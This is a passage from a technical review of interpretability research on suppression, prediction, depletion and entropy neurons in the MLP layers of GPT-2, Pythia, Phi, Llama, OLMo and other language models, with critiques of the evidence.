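| −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.20 | 0 | 2.5 | None |

The neuron in the third row suppresses a small set of tokens, as the definition requires, but its two tokens hardly count as outliers because they are a fifth of this vocabulary. If a neuron lowers a fraction $p$ of the vocabulary equally and leaves the rest unchanged, its kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$. This falls below 10, the cutoff in some of Gurnee and colleagues' plots, once $p$ exceeds about 8%. Years make up far less of GPT-2's vocabulary, so a year neuron's kurtosis is well above the cutoff. But because kurtosis depends on the size of the set relative to the vocabulary, the same cutoff isn't quite equivalent in GPT-2 and in Llama 3, which has a much larger vocabulary.

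Gurnee and colleagues use the cosine between $w_{out}$ and each token's unembedding vector instead of the raw product. This keeps tokens with unusually long vectors from dominating the result.

High kurtosis seems to be a reasonable sign of specialization in newer models too. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) looked at neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. Kurtosis rose sharply early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so it is learned rather than a by-product of how the vocabulary is laid out.

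The same study suggests that the test misses a lot. Avrahamy and colleagues took random neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B and searched for nearby directions with high kurtosis. They found up to 50 per weight vector, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. A neuron that suppresses years whenever it is active still fails the test if it also raises color words and does a dozen other things, because its overall distribution is then fairly ordinary. The surveys therefore count only specialized neurons, and a low count doesn't show that a model does little suppression.

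### The same pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues applied the test to every neuron in Stanford's five GPT-2 Medium models. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the network onward, until a sudden shift at the very end to a much larger number of suppression neurons. The curves for the five seeds are almost the same, although only about 1% of neurons match across seeds by activation. Training evidently constrains the mix of neuron types in each layer much more than it constrains what any one neuron responds to.

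All five models have tied embeddings, which could distort the result, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found largely the same pattern. Pythia has untied embeddings, parallel layers and no dropout, so the late shift to suppression doesn't depend on tied embeddings, sequential layers or dropout. However, for both families they report distributions of skew and kurtosis by layer, not the number of suppression neurons in each model. Both families also have plain MLPs with GELU.

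Suppression neurons are much more active just before the tokens they suppress, which Gurnee and colleagues explain by saying that the neurons respond when those tokens are plausible but not certain. Suppression can help the model in such cases. Suppose a neuron is active at places where a year follows 30% of the time, and earlier parts of the model give years a total probability of 50% there. Considering only whether the next token is a year, the average loss is 0.69. If the neuron lowers the probability to 30%, the average loss falls to 0.61, even though the prediction gets worse in the 30% of cases where a year does follow. Years are also much more common at these places than in text as a whole, so sorting the neuron's activations by the next token will show the highest activations before years.

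### Large differences in density

Lad and colleagues did the broadest count. The revised version of their study, from 2025, covers 16 models:

- GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL;
- Pythia 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B;
- Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Phi-2;
- Llama 3.2 1B and 3B;
- Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B.

In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end, as in Gurnee and colleagues' results. The density of both types differs greatly between families. In the better Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, presumably in the layers where each type is most common. Lad and colleagues report that these densities are 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia. Suppression neurons would then make up roughly 3% to 5% of a layer in GPT-2 and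 4% to 8% in Pythia.

Size can't explain the gap. Phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, almost the same as Pythia 1.4B, and Phi-2 is equally close to Pythia 2.8B. Training data is a more likely explanation. Microsoft trained Phi largely on textbook-style material, and Phi-1, which it trained mainly to write Python code, has fewer prediction neurons than Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 even though it is the same size as Phi-1.5. Lad and colleagues don't identify a cause, but they call the gap surprising, given that Phi models perform better than others of their size. Three Phi models are too few to show whether the extra specialized neurons contribute to that performance or merely result from cleaner data.

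Density is also a poor guide to how much suppression occurs, because a layer could have many suppression neurons that are rarely active or a few that are always active. The study's closest measure of strength is the length of the vector that each MLP adds to the residual stream, which is greatest in the final layers in all 16 models. But that vector also includes the output of every other neuron in the layer.

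*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) extends the count to looped models, which run the same block of layers several times before answering. These models mostly show the same progression as ordinary ones. In most of them, the prediction and suppression neurons are in the final layers, which run only once. In one model, Ouro, they also occur in the repeated block, so they act on every pass. The first layers of the next pass then have to turn a next-token prediction back into something more useful for further processing.

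### Token removal in OPT

OPT would be a good family for a similar count, because it ranges from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and its ReLU activations are never negative. However, researchers have documented a different kind of suppression there. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which neurons were active on more than 5 million tokens. In the first half of the network they found token detectors, neurons that respond to between one and five tokens, usually forms of the same word. To qualify, a neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors.

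One token detector, in layer 5, responds to "weather". Its output weights raise the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and lower the logit of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens they detect. Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing information about the current token. At the position of "weather", the residual stream starts as the vector for "weather" and must become a prediction of the next word, so the original vector eventually interferes with that prediction.

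A detector of this kind would lower the probability of "weather" after every occurrence of the word, whether or not the model was about to predict it again. A late suppression neuron lowers the probability of words that might come next, and it can be active in many contexts that share no single token. Their effects can be similar, since removing the current token also makes the model less likely to repeat it immediately. But the detectors respond to the current token and act in early layers, so the OPT result is not evidence that late suppression neurons recur in OPT.

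Nobody seems to have published a count of suppression neurons in OPT's late layers. Voita and colleagues looked for detectors only in the first half of the network. Dravid and colleagues included OPT when they matched neurons across families, but their measure of output weights doesn't distinguish promoting tokens from suppressing them. A count would require only the public weights. It would be misleading in OPT's early layers, because Voita and colleagues found that in some of those layers in the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on any of their text, so the output weights of those neurons had no effect. They found no such problem in the second half of the network.

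The 350-million-parameter model would need separate treatment. It normalizes after each attention and MLP block, while the other sizes normalize before each block, and it has neither the inactive nor the token-specific neurons. Apparently, a single design choice can change what a model's neurons do, even within a family.

### Why a gated neuron has no fixed sign

Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all have gated MLPs. In most of them, a neuron's activation is

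$$n = \text{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x) \times (w_{in} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(a) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

where $x$ is the normalized residual stream. (Gemma uses GELU in place of Swish.) For large positive inputs, Swish returns almost the same number, and for negative inputs it returns something between zero and about −0.3. The second factor has no such limit and can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

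Suppose a neuron's output weights lower the logit of every year token by 0.5 per unit of activation. If $w_{gate} \cdot x = 2$ and $w_{in} \cdot x = 3$, the activation is about 5.3 and the neuron lowers these logits by 2.6. If $w_{in} \cdot x = -3$ instead, the activation is −5.3 and the neuron raises them by 2.6, even though the skew of its output weights is negative in both cases.

A more basic problem is that the sign of a gated neuron's skew is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But the reversal turns a negative skew into a positive one, so it could convert all the "suppression neurons" in a Llama model into "prediction neurons" without changing the model's outputs.

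The sign of the skew in a gated model is therefore random. Training normally starts from random weights that are equally likely to have either sign, and it treats a neuron and its reversed version identically. About half of the high-kurtosis neurons in any layer should therefore have negative skew, whatever their function. Output weights alone should not show a large majority of suppression neurons in the last layers of Llama 3.2 or Qwen 2.5, the way they do in GPT-2 and Pythia. Lad and colleagues don't seem to adjust for this, so their split between prediction and suppression carries little information for these two families. The combined number of specialists is still meaningful, and the high density in Phi is unaffected because Phi's MLPs are not gated.

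Two neurons in OLMo-7B show that a neuron's effect depends on the sign of its activation as well as its output weights. The output weights of one, in the last layer, point away from "again", and those of the other, one layer earlier, point away from "when". By the usual test, both are suppression neurons. Gerstner and Schütze recorded their activations on 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. The first neuron's strongest activation was 5.1, which lowers the logit of "again", and the text continued with "Meanwhile". The second neuron's strongest activation was −6.1, which raises the logit of "when", and the text continued with "as soon as". Its strongest positive activation was only 2.7.

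Even the first neuron doesn't always suppress. On words that "again" could naturally follow, such as "once", the gate's input is slightly negative, so Swish's output is too, and the neuron weakly promotes "again".

Gerstner and Schütze guess the usual sign of a neuron's activation from weights alone by multiplying the skew by the cosine between $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$. If the two vectors point in similar directions, both factors of the activation will tend to be positive together. The product also stays the same when $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ are both reversed, as it should. But in most neurons the two input vectors are close to perpendicular, so the guess is weak, and the researchers warn that it is not very trustworthy. This method would classify the "again" neuron as a prediction neuron, which is wrong for its strongest activations.

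With this correction, OLMo-7B has 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, mostly in the final layers. Together they make up 0.5% of its 352,256 neurons. This share isn't comparable to the 25% in Phi, because only the most specialized neurons pass Gerstner and Schütze's cutoff. They set it at an excess kurtosis of about 231 so that these neurons wouldn't overlap with partition neurons.

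They also sorted all of OLMo's neurons by how the output weights relate to the two sets of input weights, treating a cosine beyond ±0.5 as a clear relation:

| What the neuron writes | All neurons | Prediction | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reverse of what both sets of input weights detect (depletion) | 847 | 187 | 0 |
| The reverse of what $w_{in}$ detects, if the gate is open (conditional depletion) | 12,483 | 87 | 1 |
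| More or less of what the gate detects, depending on $w_{in}$ (proportional change) | 23,942 | 136 | 206 |
| Something that neither set of input weights detects (orthogonal output) | 192,377 | 826 | 203 |
| More of what $w_{in}$ detects, if the gate is open (conditional enrichment) | 122,347 | 62 | 0 |
| More of what both sets of input weights detect (enrichment) | 260 | 21 | 0 |

Half of the 410 suppression neurons belong to the proportional-change group. Such a neuron might detect that "review" is a candidate for the next word, then promote or suppress it depending on whether a verb is likely, so it would be misleading to say that the neuron does only one of these. The guess about the sign is least reliable when $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$ are close to perpendicular, as they are for nearly all neurons in this group.

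The reliable solution is to run the model and record the sign of each neuron's activations. This is slower than comparing weights, which takes less than a minute per model, but it is feasible. Storing the extreme activations of every neuron in OLMo-7B took about 25 hours on one graphics processor. No one seems to have used such records to recount the suppression neurons in a gated model. We know that Llama, Qwen and OLMo have late neurons that act on small sets of tokens, but we don't yet know how many of them mainly suppress those tokens.

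### Depletion in the last layers

The sign problem doesn't affect the cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$, because reversing both vectors leaves it unchanged. Gerstner and Schütze calculated its median for each layer of 12 gated models: two from Gemma 2, four from Llama (versions 2, 3.1 and 3.2), two from OLMo, two from Qwen 2.5, and Mistral 7B and Yi-6B. In every model, the median is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. This means early neurons tend to add more of what they detect, while late neurons tend to remove some of it, which the researchers call depletion.

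If $w_{out}$ points exactly away from $w_{in}$ and the gate is open, the neuron pushes the stream back toward zero along that direction. For example, it adds a negative amount if the stream's component along $w_{in}$ is 3, and a positive amount if it is −3. When the direction stands for a candidate such as "love", the neuron lowers "love" because the model is predicting it. A copy suppression head does much the same, but unlike a depletion neuron, it can only suppress tokens that have already appeared in the text.

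This is the most consistent result about late removal in newer families, but it shows a tendency rather than a large class of specialized neurons. In OLMo-7B, fewer than 4% of neurons count as depletion neurons of either kind, and most of those are conditional. In some other models, the conditional kind hardly occurs. The directions that depletion neurons remove needn't correspond to tokens. Only one neuron in the table's depletion groups counts as a suppression neuron, though this depends on the unreliable guess about the sign.

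Depletion also appears in the opposite part of the network in older models. In GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions are mostly in the first quarter of the layers and are active very often. The token detectors in OPT are also in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that gated models are organized differently. They may be right, but the gated models are also newer and differ from GPT-2 and OPT in other ways, including normalization and training data. Nobody appears to have compared two models that differ only in the type of MLP.

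### Do these neurons sharpen the prediction or hedge it?

Lad and colleagues call the last stage of processing "residual sharpening". In their account, late suppression neurons remove leftover features and unlikely tokens, which concentrates probability on the best candidates. Gurnee and colleagues' observation about activations suggests that at least some neurons do the reverse, because they suppress tokens that are plausible in context and so make the model less sure of them.

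Suppressing tokens can either sharpen or flatten the output distribution. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Lowering the second candidate's logit by 1 changes the probabilities to 74%, 14% and 12%, which is sharper. Lowering the first candidate's logit by 1 instead gives 36%, 48% and 16%, which has higher entropy than the original. Output weights aren't enough to determine which effect occurs, because it depends on whether the suppressed tokens are the most probable ones when the neuron is active.

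Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the provisional prediction after each layer. In many models, entropy falls as suppression neurons become more common, which is consistent with sharpening. But in some Pythia models it rises in the final layers, and they accept that suppression neurons there may be reducing overconfidence. Either way, the entropy after a layer reflects everything in that layer, including its attention heads, prediction neurons and entropy neurons.

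They also tested how well individual neurons predict the next token. They built a balanced set of examples from GPT-2 XL, each with 24 tokens of context, in which the next token either was or wasn't the ending "-ing". They then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to distinguish the two cases, using the activations of 32 neurons that make "-ing" more or less likely. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Probes that combined several prediction neurons were more accurate than the model.

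The comparison with the model favors the probes, since they answer a yes-or-no question while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary. More importantly, a probe can learn from a neuron that is active before "-ing" just as easily as from one that is active everywhere else. The first would be hedging, and the second would be removing an ending that doesn't fit. Good accuracy shows that suppression neurons carry information about whether "-ing" is coming, but not which of these they do. The sign of each probe's weight would help distinguish the two.

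The 2025 revision adds an experiment that runs a block of three or five layers a second time, starting at different depths, in models from all five families and measures the entropy of the output. The idea is that if late layers sharpen the output distribution, a second pass should sharpen it further. But repeating a block repeats every head and neuron in it, so a drop in entropy wouldn't show that suppression neurons were responsible. A rise would be equally ambiguous, because almost any kind of damage can make a model uncertain. For example, when Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers of Pythia models, the output entropy rose sharply, whereas GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

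Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion neurons carry out the sharpening, but they haven't tested this by removing the neurons. Shrinking what the residual stream already contains would sharpen the prediction only if it mostly affected leftover content. Shrinking the leading candidate would make the prediction less confident. The idea that these neurons remove leftovers is also hard to reconcile with cases in which late layers suppress the right answer, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes for counting characters in Qwen2.5-3B.

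Hedging is the better supported interpretation of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined in GPT-2 Medium, because the study compared activations directly with the next token. The question is still open for the other families. Researchers could test it by removing only the suppression neurons from a late layer and checking whether the model becomes more or less confident. In Llama and Qwen, they would first have to identify those neurons from their activations.

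## Ablation tests of entropy neurons in several families

Output weights can show which neurons might be entropy neurons, but not whether those neurons affect the model's confidence. To find out, researchers have to run the model with a neuron removed and isolate the part of the neuron's effect that passes through the final normalization. Stolfo and colleagues did this in seven models from five families, which seems to be the widest test so far.

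### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

In a toy example, the residual stream has two numbers. The unembedding uses only the first, so the second is its null space. Three tokens have the unembedding rows (4, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the final normalization divides the stream by its length.

1. The stream starts as (3, 0), which has length 3. Normalization turns it into (1, 0), and the logits are 4, 2 and 0.
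2. The neuron adds (0, 5.2). The unembedding ignores this direction, so the neuron has no direct effect on the logits.
3. The stream is now (3, 5.2), which has length 6. Normalization turns it into (0.5, 0.87).
4. The logits are now 2, 1 and 0.

The entropy of the output, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, rises from about 0.44 to about 0.83 nats, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Real models differ from this example in two ways. Writing to the effective null space still changes the logits a little, so the neuron has some direct effect. LayerNorm also adds a learned constant after dividing. This constant doesn't shrink with the rest, so the ranking can shift slightly. Llama's RMSNorm has no such constant.

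Whether the stream gets longer also depends on what it already contains. If a neuron with activation $n$ adds $n\,w_{out}$ to a stream $x$, the new squared length is

$$\|x\|^2 + 2n\,(x \cdot w_{out}) + n^2\,\|w_{out}\|^2$$

The middle term is zero in the example. It is negative when the stream already has a negative component along the neuron's direction, and a moderate activation then shortens the stream and makes the model more confident.

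### Discovery in GPT-2

Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov noticed entropy neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. According to Stolfo and colleagues, Katz and Belinkov speculated that the neurons act as regularizers by adding a constant bias to the residual stream.

Gurnee and colleagues found entropy neurons again while examining the neurons with the largest weights. Training with weight decay penalizes large weights, so a neuron whose weights stay large is probably useful. In one of Stanford's GPT-2 Medium models, neuron 945 in the last layer had the 15th largest weights and the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. This was puzzling because a neuron in the last layer can influence only the output, and this one appeared to have no effect there.

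The researchers fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The normalization scale and entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. A neuron one layer earlier had output weights pointing almost the opposite way (a cosine of −0.89), and raising its activation lowered the entropy, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron. GPT-2 Small has an even more striking pair of entropy and anti-entropy neurons.

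The researchers also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, which the middle term in the formula above could explain. They warned that fixing a neuron at unusual values doesn't show that the model uses it to control uncertainty on ordinary text.

### Separating the two paths

To test the neurons at their natural activations, Stolfo and colleagues first needed candidates. They measured how much a neuron's direct effect varies between tokens:

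$$\text{LogitVar} = \text{Var}_t\big[\cos(w_{out}, u_t)\big]$$

Here $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$. A neuron that raises every logit equally has zero variance and no effect on the probabilities, since adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax output. The six neurons selected in GPT-2 Small were last-layer neurons with low variance and large weights.

A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, which measures how strongly the unembedding responds to it. In GPT-2 Small, the values drop close to zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. The model has therefore learned to give about a dozen directions almost no direct effect on the logits, although it has to represent more than 50,000 tokens with the rest. All six neurons write almost entirely to these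 dozen directions.

The null-space fraction measures this for any neuron:

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^\top w_{out}\|}{\|w_{out}\|}$$

The columns of $V_0$ are the directions with the smallest singular values, 12 of them in GPT-2 Small and 40 in LLaMA2 7B. A high $\rho$ can be misleading because perpendicular lengths combine through their squares. A neuron with $\rho = 0.9$ still has a component outside the null space that is 44% as long as its whole output vector.

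The main test compares two mean ablations of the same neuron. The first records the average absolute change in loss, the total effect (TE). The second does the same but holds the normalization scale at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect (DE). The share that depends on normalization is

$$1 - \frac{DE}{TE}$$

For example, if the loss changes by 0.010 in the first ablation and by 0.002 in the second, the share is 80%. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects hardly differed.

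The direct and normalization paths can work against each other, so the share isn't a strict division of the effect into two parts. If the direct path changes the loss on a token by 0.010 and the normalization path changes it by −0.004, the total is 0.006 and the normalization share is −67%. The share also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a neuron that barely changes the loss can have a share of 80%.

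### Strong and weak cases

| Model | Embeddings | MLP | Share that depends on normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Tied | Plain | about 80% |
| Phi-2 | Untied | Plain | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | Untied | Gated | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | Untied | Plain | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | Gated | 30–40% |

These figures are for the entropy neurons in each model's last layer. Stolfo and colleagues also found a similar overall pattern in GPT-2 Medium, but they give no separate percentage for it. For the larger models, LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B, they used small samples of 30 sequences of 256 tokens.

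None of the obvious design choices separates the strong cases from the weak ones. Both groups include models with tied and untied embeddings, and with plain and gated MLPs. LLaMA2 and Gemma both use RMSNorm but are in different groups. Size doesn't explain the difference either, because Pythia 1B and Gemma 2B are between GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B in size. The researchers suspect that architecture and training settings cause the difference but don't identify which ones.

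The neurons in LLaMA2 7B also behave as the mechanism predicts. On 4,000 tokens, removing them one at a time changed the entropy a good deal but rarely changed which token the model ranked first.

The weaker neurons in Pythia and Gemma write to the same kind of direction as the stronger entropy neurons, and normalization carries much more of their effect than it does for ordinary neurons. In this sense the mechanism recurs. But most of their effect on the loss remains when the normalization scale is frozen, so that part can't be attributed to normalization, and they don't fit the definition of a neuron that has little direct effect on the logits. They may have a second function, or the unembedding in these models may map the supposed null space to the logits more strongly. They could reasonably be called partial entropy neurons.

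Choosing a different cutoff for the null space wouldn't remove the difference between the models, because the cutoff affects $\rho$ but not $1 - DE/TE$.

### Dropout as a possible cause

GPT-2 was trained with dropout and Pythia was not, so dropout could explain the difference between them. Stolfo and colleagues reasoned that dropout encourages redundancy, which should make the rows of the unembedding matrix linearly dependent and would leave some directions with no direct effect on the logits.

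The singular values of the unembedding were generally lower in Pythia 160M with dropout than without it, and the gap was widest among the ten or so smallest values. This comparison is the only controlled test of any cause, and it supports the claim that dropout enlarges the null space.

This comparison doesn't show that dropout produces entropy neurons. The researchers compared only the unembeddings and report no ablations of neurons in either version. With one model of each kind, we also can't tell how much the singular values would vary between seeds. Measuring $1 - DE/TE$ in both versions would extend the test and take fairly little compute.

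Dropout can't be necessary for entropy neurons, because Pythia 410M and 1B have at least partial ones without it, and LLaMA2 7B, which Meta apparently also trained without dropout, has some of the strongest. Dropout might still explain part of the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia, but something else must produce them in Llama.

### Taking the normalization away

If entropy neurons work through the final normalization, they should stop working in a model that has none. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this in GPT-2. They replaced the varying scale in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements so it could adapt. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy for just as long with its LayerNorms intact.

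The three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium were the same in the original model and in both fine-tuned copies. Removing all three from the original lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the fine-tuned control. In the fine-tuned copy without LayerNorm, removing them changed neither entropy nor loss.

These results are strong evidence for the mechanism in GPT-2, but they also show that surveys of weights can identify neurons that have no effect. The three neurons do nothing in the model without LayerNorm, yet they kept their large output weights and low logit variance. The control, which had the same neurons and a working LayerNorm, also relied on them less than the original model did.

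The model without LayerNorm was more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86, and its calibration was worse. In GPT-2 Small, removing the top three entropy neurons from the control lowered its entropy to the level of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 2%, so those neurons don't account for the whole difference between the models.

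Baroni and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL behaved differently, and that removing its top three neurons made the model more confident "rather than" less. But they also found that GPT-2 Medium became more confident, with lower entropy, so they probably meant that entropy rose in GPT-2 XL. If so, GPT-2 XL's top three neurons make it more confident on balance, as anti-entropy neurons would, and the direction of the effect varies within one family.

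The same study suggests that normalization matters for ordinary components too. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution with a frozen scale missed the exact effect on the correct token's logit by an average of 49% of the effect's typical size. Entropy neurons are unusual because they have so little influence except through normalization.

### Hedging on repeated text

Repeated text is useful for studying these neurons because models become very confident when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from web text and repeated each one. GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell sharply in the repeated half, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

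The researchers then capped each neuron's activation in the second half at its average from the first. Capping neuron 2378 in the last layer cut the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron raises entropy, as attention head L10H7 does, and normally makes the model much less certain. For two of the others, the cap slightly raised the entropy. On web text that happened to repeat a six-token phrase, capping neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 20%.

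On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents much larger losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active there and reduced the loss.

To find out what entropy neurons respond to, the researchers forced induction heads to attend only to the first token, as heads often do when they are inactive. Doing this to one head, L5H1, reduced neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text reduced the activation only to about 8. That average contains no information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to the text being repeated.

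The induction heads' signal reaches the neurons indirectly. For five of the six neurons, the heads' direct contribution was not especially strong, and later components such as L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contributed more. Adding the heads' average output in the first half of the text, where nothing had repeated yet, made little difference, so a generic repetition signal isn't enough to activate the neurons.

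The tests on individual heads cover only GPT-2 Small. In LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons were also among the last-layer neurons whose activations changed most on repeated text. As in GPT-2 Small, limiting the strongest one to its average activation lowered entropy, improved predictions where the model was right and worsened them where it was wrong.

### Neurons that follow token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues found a second type of last-layer neuron that affects confidence, the token frequency neuron. It raises or lowers every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. It can therefore move the output toward these frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the context gives little information about the next token. In Pythia 410M, more uncertain predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies.

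Token frequency neurons are tested like entropy neurons, but instead of the normalization scale, the test holds constant the part of the logits that follows token frequency. The researchers found these neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, up to about 60% of their effect depended on token frequency. Removing them from Pythia 1B shifted the output toward or away from the token frequencies about as much as removing entropy neurons did, while in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had much larger effects. Pythia may regulate its confidence partly through token frequency neurons, which would fit its weaker entropy neurons, but two models are too few to establish a trade-off.

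One neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the output toward the token frequencies, which implies that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. The neuron lowers the model's confidence on ordinary text, but limiting it to its average activation on repeated passages raised the output entropy, which suggests that it increases confidence there.

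### Do entropy neurons prevent copying?

The link with induction heads suggests that entropy neurons might keep a model from copying its context. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can answer from the context ("Italy"), from memory ("France") or with something else ("Spain").

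The researchers selected about 6 to 14 last-layer neurons with low logit variance and a high null-space fraction in each of five models. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and counted how many answers switched between these three sources. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons.

| Model | All answers that changed source | Percentile among random sets | "Something else" to context (random sets) | Memory to context (random sets) |
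|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

The last two columns give shares of the prompts that the model originally answered that way. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying. The direction of the changes mostly supports this conclusion, but the effects are small, and the neurons rank in the top 1% of random sets only in Phi-1.5 and Llama 3.

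The neurons also do little to keep the model from switching from a memorized answer to one in the context. In four of the five models, the clearest shift toward the context after removing the neurons came from answers that had matched neither memory nor context. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, fewer answers switched from memory to context than when random neurons were removed. Mistral is the exception, because its answers shifted to the context from memory and not from other answers. In Llama 3, removing the neurons also moved 3.1% of the answers that had matched neither source to memory, so copying from the context wasn't the only behavior that increased.

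A more basic problem is that the models always gave the token with the highest logit. Rescaling the logits can't change which token ranks highest in Llama or Mistral, and can hardly do so in the other models. No later position uses a last-layer neuron's output, so the neuron can't affect the answer indirectly either. The changed answers must therefore come mostly from the neurons' direct effects on the logits other than rescaling. The experiment shows that these neurons have side effects on copying, but it doesn't test their main effect, which is on confidence. Testing that would require sampling answers from the model's probabilities, since a less confident model would then copy less often.

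The results also depend on the replacement value. Replacing activations with their most common value instead of their average made GPT-2 change source on 93.8% of prompts. Llama 3 changed source on 99.5% of prompts when the replacement was three standard deviations above the average, or the highest observed value if that was lower. Such activations are unusual, so these results reveal little about normal operation. With the median or the most common value, Llama 3 changed source on only 0.1% of prompts, and its neurons no longer stood out clearly from random sets. Phi-1.5 was the most stable, at 1.0% to 1.3% across all replacement values.

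In Llama 3 8B, the selected neurons have smaller output weights than most others in the layer, whereas in GPT-2 they have larger ones. An entropy neuron has to add a long vector to change the normalization, which a gated neuron with small weights could still do if its activations were large. Tighidet and colleagues did not measure entropy or how much of the neurons' effect depends on normalization, so it is unclear whether these neurons work as entropy neurons.

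### Evidence from newer models

The best evidence from newer models comes from work on answering questions using supplied documents. In *INTRYGUE*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) asked why entropy is a poor guide to whether such answers are correct. They suspected that induction heads raise confidence by copying from the document but also activate entropy neurons, which lower it.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most of the 15 candidate neurons were more active when the induction heads were more active. Removing the strongest induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B reduced the neurons' activity in both models. Removing random heads did not consistently reduce it. These results extend the link between induction heads and entropy neurons from GPT-2 Small to much larger models and to text that doesn't simply repeat itself.

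They also removed 30 candidate neurons and measured the entropy of the answers. The entropy fell, as their argument requires, although their text describes an increase. They plotted the entropy before removal minus the entropy after it, and the values are positive. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layer made no significant difference.

Bazarova and colleagues chose the neurons by low logit variance alone and did not freeze the normalization scale, so they don't show how much of the neurons' effect depends on that scale. Low variance makes a large direct effect less likely, but the 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma is a reason not to assume that normalization accounts for nearly all of the neurons' effect. For Qwen3, they report a correlation between the heads and the neurons but no test of how removing the heads affects the neurons.

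*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the ten strongest candidate entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and found that the two sets largely overlapped and had similar weights. It concludes that entropy neurons can't explain why the base model and the assistant differ in confidence. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the comparison used only weights. The fine-tuned GPT-2 models kept the same entropy neurons but relied on them less or not at all, and the same could happen in an assistant. Removing the neurons from each version and comparing the effects would show whether it does.

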